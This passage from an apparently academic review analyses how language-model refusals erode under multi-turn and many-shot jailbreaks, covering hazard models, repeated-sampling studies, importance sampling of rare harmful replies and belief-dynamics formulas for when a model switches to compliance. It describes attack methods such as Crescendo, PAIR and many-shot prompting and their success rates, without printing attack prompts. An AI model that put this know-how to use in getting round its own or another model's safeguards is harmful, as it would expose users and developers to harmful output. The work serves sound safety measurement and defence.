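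Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply a full hazard model to AI agents that use tools, but their clock counts something else. One unit of time is a whole new attack strategy, which may itself take up to ten turns, and each goal gets up to ten strategies. The model for goal i is

h_i(s | x) = h_i0(s) × exp(βx)

where s is the number of the strategy, x describes the conditions (here, mainly the language of the attack), and β measures their effect. Each goal has its own baseline hazard, h_i0, so differences in difficulty between goals do not distort the comparison of languages. They found, for example, that attacks in Telugu had a lower hazard than attacks in English on Qwen3-Next, while attacks in Urdu had a higher one on Gemini 3 Flash.

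These hazards show diminishing returns from repeated attempts. Doubling the number of strategies allowed from five to ten raised the average harmful-task score by only 3 to 5 points out of 100 on each of five models. But every strategy begins a new conversation, so the hazards do not show whether risk grows within one. Using the same method but counting turns instead of strategies would be a very good way to study erosion, because the separate baselines would remove much of the problem of mixed difficulty.

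### Sudden and cumulative drift

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) counts turns within a conversation, but it studies changed answers rather than lost refusals. A model first answers a factual question correctly, then receives up to eight follow-up messages pressing it to change its answer. Failure is the first wrong answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns.

Drift is how far the conversation's subject moves, measured by turning each user message into a vector that represents its meaning. Sudden drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between one message and the next, and cumulative drift is the sum of these changes so far. Sudden drift raised the hazard sharply, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o (a ratio above 1 means higher risk). Cumulative drift appeared protective, and in a second type of statistical model it multiplied the expected time to failure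 by 1.4 to 2.6.

The result for sudden drift is plausible, although the first type of model assumes a constant effect on the hazard, and the effect changed over the conversation. The protective effect of cumulative drift is much less convincing. The second type of model summarises drift over a conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. If the summary includes all the turns up to the failure, cumulative drift will look protective even if it has no effect. The paper also contradicts itself by describing the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

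The timing of the failures suggests that the risk of a first failure rose as conversations went on. Of 140 conversations that Li and colleagues set aside for testing, 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. If the risk had been constant over the eight rounds, the average would have been below 4.5. Repeated pressure may therefore make a model more likely to abandon its factual answers, unless the more persuasive follow-ups tended to come later. Refusals may behave differently, because developers train models specifically to refuse.

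### Does the conversation matter beyond the extra tries?

The timing of first failures doesn't rule out fresh attempts as the cause, and they may well be, so it helps to vary the number of tries and the history separately. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tries by comparing five attack methods under their original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and under a common limit of ten exchanges with no restarts. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81% to 46%, X-Teaming's from 57% to 32%, and ActorBreaker's from 35% to 15%. Crescendo's stayed at about 24%, and a fifth method's fell by only 6 percentage points. For three of the five methods, a good part of the reported success came from having more chances.

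*MUSE* includes PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure and sends the new version without the earlier conversation. With the same attacking model and ten-turn limit, PAIR obtained full compliance in 75% of runs, compared with 28% for Crescendo and 27% for Violent Durian. Repeated attempts can therefore work even when the target model accumulates no context. The attacker does learn from each failure, so PAIR's hazard may not be constant even though the target starts afresh each time.

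This comparison doesn't prove that history is useless to an attacker. With a different attacking model, on a subset of 50 goals, Crescendo's success rate rose from 25% to 69% and PAIR's from 69% to 83%. Much of the original gap may have reflected how well the first attacking model could carry out each method.

The most direct test is to send the same final message with and without the conversation that led up to it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with seven models and 1,500 scripted conversations of five user messages each. The table gives the attack success rates:

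| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Without | Offensive content, with history | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

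Extra tries can't explain a result like GPT-4o Mini's on illegal activities. Five independent attempts at 0.7% each would succeed only about 3% of the time, far below 33.5%. The earlier conversation made this model more likely to comply with this kind of request. But the effect was small for Claude 3 Haiku and slightly reversed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on offensive content the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. All of these models are now old, and their successors may not respond to history in the same way.

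The design also compares only a full history with none, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o Mini's resistance weakened a little with each message or dropped all at once after one of them. Testing that would require adding the earlier messages back one at a time.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, come close to this. They took successful attacks, removed the earliest user messages, and sent the rest in a new conversation where the model wrote fresh replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that matched the original attack's result. On average, about half of the messages were enough. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time.

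This fits badly with the idea that success requires a long build-up of pressure. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the discarded turns mainly to find out what to ask.

However, this measurement has a problem because replies vary by chance, and a search for the shortest sequence that works gives every length its own chance to succeed. Suppose history makes no difference and each replay has a 20% chance of success regardless of length. If the researchers try each length once and leave out the attacks where no replay works, the shortest successful sequence will average 72% of the messages for two-turn attacks and 51% for five-turn attacks. The paper reports 73% and 51% for X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B.

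The agreement may be a coincidence, but it leaves two readings of the result. Either the model needs about half of the history, or it needs none and each replay succeeds or fails by chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. Repeating each length twenty times would show whether the chance of success grows as more of the history is restored, and whether it grows smoothly or all at once.

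Replaying the full history unchanged is an equally important control because it shows how much the outcome varies by chance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) included this control in a study of ordinary tasks. In selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing the model's earlier replies improved later results more than generating the replies again did. Some earlier replies helped, some hurt and some made no difference, and the most recent ones were not consistently the most important. If refusals depend on history in the same uneven way, the risk in a single conversation could rise at one turn and fall at the next, and the number of turns would be a poor guide to how close the model is to complying.

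## At a given turn, is refusal nearly all-or-nothing?

If models flip abruptly from refusing to complying, the compliance probabilities p for many prefixes at the same turn should cluster near 0 and near 1, with few in between. Gradual erosion would leave many prefixes in the middle. Researchers have done a lot of resampling on single requests but very little inside conversations.

### How many replies are enough?

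If the number of replies per prefix, n, is small, chance distorts the chart badly. If n is 1, every estimate is 0 or 1, so even prefixes that all had a p of 50% would look perfectly all-or-nothing. With five replies, a prefix whose p is 95% gives at least one non-compliant reply 23% of the time, which moves it from a peak to the middle. A prefix whose p is 80% gives five compliant replies 33% of the time, which moves it from the middle to a peak.

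If p were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, every count of compliant replies from 0 to n would be equally likely too. All n replies would then agree for 2 / (n + 1) of prefixes, which is 100% for one reply, 33% for five and 9.5% for twenty. Agreement well above this baseline suggests that p is concentrated near 0 and 1.

### Most harmful requests get the same answer every time

Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests, which appeared in December 2025 and was last revised in October 2026, measures the consistency of each model's twenty replies with a stability index:

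index = number of replies with the most common label / 20

A request with 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers scores 0.5. Twenty identical labels score 1, and the lowest possible score is about a third. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8.

| Model | Mean index | Requests with any change of label | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% |
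| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% |

About three quarters of requests got the same label all twenty times. The index counts a partial answer as a separate label, so a request that always got a partial answer would score a perfect 1. Partial answers made up 15.8% of replies in *RefusalBench* (2026), which gave biology research prompts to a panel of frontier models.

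When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, only 11.4% of requests had mixed results. In other words, the estimate of p was exactly 0 or 1 about 89% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an even spread. That looks like strong support for the all-or-nothing view, but nearly all of the agreement is at one end. The study found at least one full answer in 454 combinations of request and model, out of 3,504. Together with the 11.4%, this implies roughly the following split:

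| Fully compliant replies out of 20 | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1 to 19 | 11% |
| 20 | 2% |

So there is a tall peak at refusal and hardly any at compliance. The models responded consistently to most requests, but of the requests that a model granted at least once, only about one in eight got full compliance every time. This conflicts with a simple all-or-nothing account, although plain requests with no prior conversation may not tell us much about prefixes that an attacker has already worked on.

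The unstable requests were concentrated in areas where the rules are unclear. Nearly nine in ten of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model has no settled answer on whether reproducing protected text is harmful. The category figures are rough because they come from matching keywords. They imply about 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, more than the total of about 125 for Llama 3.1 8B.

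The twenty replies also don't share a single p, because they come from four temperatures. Averaged over the four models, the label changed across five random seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. A model's refusals may therefore look nearly all-or-nothing at one temperature and less so at another.

Judge noise has the opposite effect, making requests with consistent replies look mixed. If a judge mislabelled just 1% of replies at random, about 18% of perfectly consistent requests would show a change of label somewhere in twenty runs. Larsen measured part of this noise by finding requests where all five replies at temperature 0 were byte-identical. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests on Qwen 2.5, but for only 1 of 643 on Llama. On the two models labelled by two judges, keeping only the replies they agreed on cut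 the share of requests with any label change from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the discarded replies were probably real borderline cases, so the true share could lie between these figures or outside them.

### Asking newer models again

Larsen's models are small and fairly old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, includes data on repeated requests to six commercial models. The study sent each model 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks once, then sent the refused ones four more times, except those from the openly harmful benchmarks. Two judges from other companies labelled every reply. A request counted as mixed if the judges agreed on the labels for at least three of its four repeats and those labels included both a refusal and a non-refusal.

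| Model | Refused requests with enough agreed labels | Mixed on asking again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 15.0% |

If p were evenly spread before the first refusal, about 60% of these requests would have been mixed. So when one of these models refuses, its next reply will usually be a refusal too.

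The exact shares are much less reliable. Judges disagree most about borderline replies, so leaving out disputed labels removes many of the requests most likely to be mixed. Under the loosest counting rule, the mixed share rose to between 22% and 35% for every model. Four more replies will also usually fail to detect a low p, since a request with a p of 5% would get four straight refusals 81% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may look steady partly because its default sampling is close to deterministic. In the study's main experiment, 23% of pairs of its replies to the same request in the same condition were byte-identical.

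In commercial systems, a separate filter may block a request before the model can answer it. In the first round, the provider's filter stopped 794 prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. Counting both as refusals would mix two mechanisms. If the filter treats a given prompt the same way every time, the system will look more all-or-nothing than the model is.

The study also took 265 mixed requests that asked for something usable, such as instructions or a script, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. For 263 of the rewritten requests, none of the four new replies was an agreed refusal. This one change moved p from somewhere in the middle to near 1.

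Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Furina*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that safety has a band of instability rather than a crisp boundary, and that within this band chance can decide whether a model refuses. The repeat-asking data support this, since every model had some mixed requests, but most refused requests seem to lie outside the band. Whether refusal erodes gradually or flips abruptly depends on how wide the band is compared with how far one turn can move a conversation.

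### What twenty refusals can hide

A model that refuses a request twenty times in a row could have a 1% chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance. To measure some of these small probabilities, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, to five open models and sampled 10,000 replies per query from each model at temperature 1.0. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

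*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also used repeated sampling and reaches a similar view, suggesting that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". But judge errors matter a lot at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of queries that the model always refused. The 74% is therefore good evidence that p is often above zero, but not a reliable measure of how often.

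Even 10,000 replies can't measure a p of one in a million, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They changed the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, drew k replies mostly from this altered model, and corrected for the change:

estimated p = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Here h is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and Q is the probability under the altered model that produced it. A reply that is a thousand times as likely under the altered model as under the original gets a weight of 1/1000. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

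Another model then reworded each query 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one query, the most effective rewording raised p on Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%, or from −16 to −1 in log-odds. The best result of 25 is weak evidence of what a typical rewording does, but it shows that a single message can move a model's log-odds by more than the ten units in the first section's example of a flip.

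The peak at zero is therefore partly a product of the scale. Requests with a p of 1% and one in a million are almost indistinguishable on a percentage chart, but they are more than nine units apart in log-odds.

### Two peaks without a switch

The same compression can turn a distribution with one peak into a distribution with two. Let L be the log-odds of compliance, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−L), and suppose that L follows a bell curve across prefixes, with mean 0 and variance σ². L then has a single peak at 0, which corresponds to a p of 50%, and nothing inside the model has two states.

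To find how p is distributed, multiply the bell curve by the amount of L that fits into a small change in p. That amount is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is smallest at 50% and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The density of p is therefore

f(p) ∝ exp(−L² / 2σ²) × 1 / (p(1 − p))

The first factor favours the middle and the second favours the ends. To see which wins, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to L, using dp/dL = p(1 − p):

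d(log f) / dL = −L/σ² + 2p − 1

At L = 0, p is 1/2 and the slope is zero, so the middle is either a peak or a trough. The second derivative at that point settles it:

−1/σ² + 2p(1 − p) = −1/σ² + 1/2

This is negative when σ² is below 2, giving a single peak at 50%, and positive when σ² is above 2, giving a trough at 50% with a peak on each side. When σ² is 2, the standard deviation of L is only 1.4, and about two thirds of prefixes have a p between 20% and 80%.

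| Variance of log-odds | Peaks in p | Prefixes with p between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 50%, with a flat top | 88% |
| 4 | 2% and 98% | 73% |
| 25 | Very near 0% and 100% | 34% |
| 100 | Very near 0% and 100% | 17% |

Two peaks therefore do not prove that there is an internal switch, or even show that refusal is nearly all-or-nothing. At a variance of 4, the peaks are at 2% and 98%, but nearly three quarters of prefixes have a refusal probability between 10% and 90%.

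Differences between requests alone could quite plausibly produce a variance above 2 in the log-odds. In Biroli's repeated-sampling data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the logarithm of p had a standard deviation of 1.76 across prompts, or a variance of about 3.1. When p is small, its logarithm is nearly the same as its log-odds. Most prompts there had a low p, so the distribution of p had one peak near zero, much like Larsen's. But if a conversation added the same amount to the log-odds of every prompt until the average prompt reached 50%, the variance would stay the same and the distribution of p would have two peaks.

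Lowering the temperature T can also split one peak into two. When a model chooses between two tokens, the log-odds are the difference in their scores divided by T, so lowering T from 1 to 0.7 roughly doubles the variance of the log-odds across prefixes. If that variance is 1.1 at T = 1, the distribution of refusal probabilities would have one peak there and two at T = 0.7, with no change to the model.

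A chart of log-odds would be a better test than a chart of p. Two clusters with a gap between them would suggest that something switches, while one broad hump would not. But a mix of easy and hard requests could also produce two clusters.

### How a reply becomes committed

All-or-nothing behaviour can also arise within a single reply. Each token joins the prefix as soon as the software draws it, so p keeps changing while the model writes. If q_t is the probability that the reply starts with token t, and p_t is the compliance probability after that start, then

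p = Σ_t q_t × p_t

Suppose every refusal opens with a particular token that no answer opens with, and the model samples that token half the time. Before the reply, p is 50%. After the first token, p is either 0% or 100%, so the reply is fully committed. A sharp commitment within a reply therefore doesn't imply that p moves sharply between turns.

Small chat models come fairly close to this example. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sampled answers to open-ended questions on hazardous topics, 10 per question from Llama 3.1 8B and 8 per question from Qwen3 8B. Llama began most of its refusals but almost none of its compliant answers with "I", and the same was true of Qwen with "I" or "As". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared replies to refused requests with replies to successful jailbreaks of the same requests. The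 two replies began with the same word in 10.0% of pairs for a Llama model and 5.5% for Gemma 2.

These results show that a response's first word usually indicates whether the model will refuse, but they don't show that the word causes the outcome. The first word is also a less reliable sign in newer models. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. A test that looked only for such phrases put its refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%. The same test undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which tends to refuse more conversationally.

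A reasoning model could commit to refusing or complying at any point in its chain of thought. To find that point, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence, had the model finish from there ten times, and scored the final answers for compliance from 0 to 1. The outcome is settled once the ten scores stop varying.

They did this for 32 prompts on each of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They chose prompts whose outcomes varied a lot between chains but hardly at all between answers from the same chain. The first condition means that roughly a quarter to three quarters of the replies to each prompt complied, so both models have prompts with an intermediate p. The second guarantees that the outcome is settled by the end of the chain, so the only finding is when in the chain it is settled.

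In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, variation in compliance fell sharply near the start and often vanished after one sentence. The team tested this by supplying the opening sentence and sampling 15 completions. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

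In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually along the chain. That decline is an average over 32 prompts, so it could hide sudden commitments that occur at different sentences in different chains, just as a smooth average over conversations can hide flips. The few individual chains that Yamaguchi and colleagues show also change gradually, but ten completions per sentence are too few to rule out a jump. The two models differ in size as well as training, so we can't attribute the contrast to distillation alone.

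Two other studies tracked internal signals instead of outcomes. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's activations. They applied it at every token of the reasoning chain in a range of reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, including the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the chain, and then dropped steeply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

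Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the start of the chain of thought. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured how strongly the activations of three distilled reasoning models pointed the same way. Across 100 harmful prompts per model, the reasoning models' scores fell further below those of their chat counterparts at the first token they generated. The gap widened by 189% of the average size of the scores for the 8B-parameter model, 100% for the 14B and only 20% for the 7B.

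For the distilled Llama 8B model, one study found that the outcome was often settled after the first sentence, another found a drop in refusal at the end of the chain, and a third found a drop at its first token. The resampling result is the most direct evidence about p because it comes from counting what the model goes on to do. If a chain is already bound to end in compliance after one sentence, a probe that reads "refusal" until the last few tokens can't be tracking p. The probe may be detecting that the request is harmful, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to harmless ones, which differ in topic as well as in refusal. However, the prompts differed between the studies, so both patterns could be real.

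Some causal evidence supports the drop at the first token. When Yang and colleagues forced the chain to begin with a single safety-related token, the share of unsafe answers fell from 37% to 4% on the 8B model and from 49% to 20% on the 7B. But in normal use, most chains began with a word like "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse. Replacing the first token can therefore change the outcome, but that token probably does not explain why one ordinary chain ends in refusal and another in compliance. The rest of the opening sentence is a more likely explanation.

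### No measurements from turn to turn

We know of no study that samples refusal many times at successive turns of the same conversation, though one may exist. The claim that the distribution of p has two peaks at a given turn of a multi-turn jailbreak therefore rests on single-turn data and inference.

The closest data are the paired replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversation trees, but they published only the pooled rates. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending importance sampling to whole conversations, with a second model simulating the user, but did not run it because of the computation it requires.

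*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a study outside safety, found a turn-by-turn change that looks like a step. It tested whether models keep to a user's constraints while developing an idea over several turns, with 38 runs per condition. When the user's messages applied pressure, the share of Gemini Flash-Lite's runs that broke the constraints rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, and then only to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21%. Each run was a separate conversation, so these are averages over different prefixes, and a model may well treat a user's constraints differently from a harmful request. Still, the result shows that most of a change can happen in one turn even when the average starts far from zero.

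Resampling at every turn would also let researchers estimate step size, the change in log-odds per turn. Moving from a p of 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of log-odds, so a conversation that climbs one unit per turn spends about four turns in that range, while one that climbs ten units per turn usually skips it. Suppose researchers resampled every turn of a set of ten-turn conversations that all went from refusal to compliance. If 5% of prefixes fell in the range, conversations would be spending an average of half a turn there, which implies steps of about nine units. If 40% did, the steps would be about one unit. Conversations that stall, turn back or never reach compliance would complicate the calculation, but it needs only rough estimates of p, so twenty replies per prefix would probably be enough.

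## How can steady accumulation of evidence produce a sudden switch?

Nobody seems to have measured how far each turn of a conversation moves a model away from refusal, but researchers have measured something close to it in many-shot jailbreaks, where they can add examples one at a time. Their results led to a formula in which each example adds a little evidence, with no sudden jumps, yet behaviour can change almost completely over a short run of examples.

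The work began with Anil, Durmus and colleagues, who presented *Many-shot Jailbreaking* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Their prompts failed completely against Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. To see what happened in between, they measured the log-probability of the unwanted reply, which registers progress even when success is far too rare to show up in samples. The average followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

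−(average log-probability) = C × n^(−r) + F

C and r are positive constants fitted to the data, and F is a floor. When F is zero, the trend is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Suppose the unwanted reply is a single word, C is 20, r is 1 and F is 0. The probability of that word is 2% after 5 examples, 37% after 20 and 92% after 256. On a percentage chart, the attack seems to fail and then start working, but the straight line on logarithmic axes shows no sudden change.

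This measure is close to the compliance probability p only when the reply is one word, as in the yes-or-no personality questions that Anil and colleagues used in some of their tests. For longer replies, it gives the probability of one particular text, whereas p is the total probability of all replies that would comply.

They also found power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore probably relies on in-context learning, language models' ordinary ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not fully independently, since Panickssery had also worked on the original paper.

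### Two hypotheses and a running total

A power law describes the trend but doesn't explain it. Bigelow and colleagues, whose personality-question experiments produced the S-shaped curve described earlier, offer an explanation in a November 2025 paper (revised March 2026). They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about how to behave, the unwanted persona and the default.

Before any examples, the log-odds of the persona relative to the default are b, which is well below zero for behaviour that developers have trained the model to avoid. Each example of an assistant answering as the persona would is evidence for the persona and raises the log-odds. If every example counted equally, the total evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

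In practice, later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law to describe this, so that the nth example contributes A × n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. The first N examples together contribute roughly

A × (1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + N^(−a)) ≈ A / (1 − a) × N^(1−a)

and g stands for A / (1 − a). When a is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so four times as many examples give twice as much evidence.

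The last ingredient is steering, in which researchers push the model's activations along a chosen direction while it reads. They find the direction much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. If the model represents the persona along that direction, a push of strength m should add a fixed amount, s × m, to the log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains. The whole model is then

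log-odds = b + s × m + g × N^(1−a)

The crossover point, N*, is the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes as likely as the default. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = (−(b + s × m) / g)^(1 / (1−a))

### Same crossover, different curves

With no steering and an a of 0.5, the crossover comes at 36 examples when b is −6 and g is 1. It also comes at 36 examples when b is −18 and g is 3. In that second case the model starts out far less likely to show the behaviour, but each example moves it three times as far.

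| Examples | p when b = −6, g = 1 | p when b = −18, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0000015% |
| 9 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.25% |
| 25 | 27% | 5% |
| 36 | 50% | 50% |
| 49 | 73% | 95% |
| 64 | 88% | 99.8% |

p climbs from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples in the first case, and between about 28 and 45 in the second. Someone who tested only 16 and 64 examples would see a moderate rise in the first case and a complete reversal in the second. The same smooth process produces both results, and it looks gradual or abrupt depending on how strong the prior is and how much each example counts.

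Without steering, one more example at the crossover adds about (1 − a) × |b| / N* to the log-odds. That is 0.08 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or about 2 and 6 percentage points of p. With one example per turn, both cases would count as gradual erosion.

One more example can flip the model only if a few examples are enough to overturn a strong prior. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports what looks like such a case. Two worked sums that used the minus sign to mean addition changed every tested frontier model's answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11. The formula can produce a switch this sharp if b = −18, a = 0.5 and the crossover is at 1.5 examples, which gives a p of 4% after one example and 94% after two. But models are not trained to refuse a harmless change of notation, so the result does not show how few examples could overturn a refusal.

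Steering moves the crossover without changing how much evidence each example supplies. In the first case, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers N* from 36 to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it from 36 to 64. Steering against an unwanted behaviour would therefore delay the switch, but enough additional examples would still cause it.

Bigelow and colleagues found roughly this pattern for small amounts of steering. Stronger steering had less and less additional effect, and very strong steering disrupted the model's behaviour, so its answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

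### How well does the formula predict?

The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with "yes" as the persona's answer to half of them, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues tested up to 128 examples and averaged the results over 100 random sequences for every combination of length and steering strength. For each model and persona, they fitted four numbers (b, s, g and a) to 725 of these averages. They then hid a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, refitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The table gives the correlations between prediction and measurement:

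| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first column is a lenient test because many of the averages lie on a long plateau near 100%, and almost any S-shaped curve that rose in about the right place would correlate well with them. The formula also predicts the crossover well, which is harder. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. If its priors are about as strong as the smaller models', the slope formula implies that its curves are steeper per example.

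However, the tests held out certain steering strengths rather than longer prompts. At every strength used for fitting, the fit included the full range of prompt lengths. The tests therefore don't show whether a curve fitted to prompts of up to 20 examples could predict a switch at 80, which is closer to what a defender would need.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test prediction from short prompts. They also start from competing hypotheses, but in their formula every example counts equally:

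p = (P₊^(Kn+1) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) × ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) × ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) × ρ₋)

Here p is the probability of the next example's answer, ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the matching and competing hypotheses, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities they give that answer, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The formula makes p a weighted average of P₊ and P₋, and the weight shifts towards P₊ as examples accumulate. The log-odds between the hypotheses are log(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + Kn × log(P₊ / P₋), so they rise linearly with the number of examples, n.

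Arora and colleagues fitted this Bayesian formula and three rivals to the first 5% of each curve from small models trained on artificial data, then predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best. When they fitted the formulas to the whole curve on seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

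The belief-dynamics formula and the original power law can't both be exactly right. Under a power law with no floor, every doubling of the number of examples divides −log p by the same factor. Under the belief-dynamics formula with b = −6 and g = 1, going from 64 to 128 examples divides it by 26, and going from 128 to 256 divides it by 108. The disagreement barely shows on a percentage chart because p is already above 99% at 128 examples. Under both formulas, p can rise steeply without any jump in the evidence, and the existing fits to p do little to show which formula is correct at the extremes.

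### Safety training can move the switch or spread it out

Anil and colleagues measured how standard safety training changed the power law. Training made the unwanted reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not lower the exponent r, so each doubling of the examples still helped the attacker. Training the model to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples had much the same effect when they tested prompts of up to 30. Arora and colleagues found something similar when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still produced it.

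Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, and the slope became much flatter. For prompts that taught the model to insult the user, it went from −0.013 to 0.001, flat within the margin of error. With 48 examples, the original model was highly susceptible to jailbreaking, while the fine-tuned one was almost never jailbroken. Their training prompts had up to 65 examples instead of ten, which plausibly explains the difference. They tested no more than 48 examples, so their results do not show that the protection extends far beyond the lengths used in training. For one dataset, they project that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples.

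In the belief-dynamics model, a lower prior corresponds to a more negative b, and a flatter slope is roughly a smaller g. Both delay the switch, but they affect its sharpness differently:

| Change, with a = 0.5 | N* | Examples over which p goes from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = −6, g = 1) | 36 | 14 to 67 |
| Stronger prior (b = −12, g = 1) | 144 | 96 to 202 |
| Weaker evidence (b = −6, g = 0.5) | 144 | 58 to 269 |

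A developer who measured only N* would find the two defences equally good. But with the stronger prior, p stays very low for longer and then climbs over a shorter stretch. So training that makes a model refuse more firmly at the start could make its eventual failure look more abrupt, even though the attacker needs four times as many examples.

### From personas to harmful requests

Answering "yes" to a question about one's personality is very different from giving someone dangerous instructions. Safety training may suppress dangerous instructions more strongly. A model can also move from refusing to helping partially, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. Bigelow and colleagues note that they considered only binary concepts.

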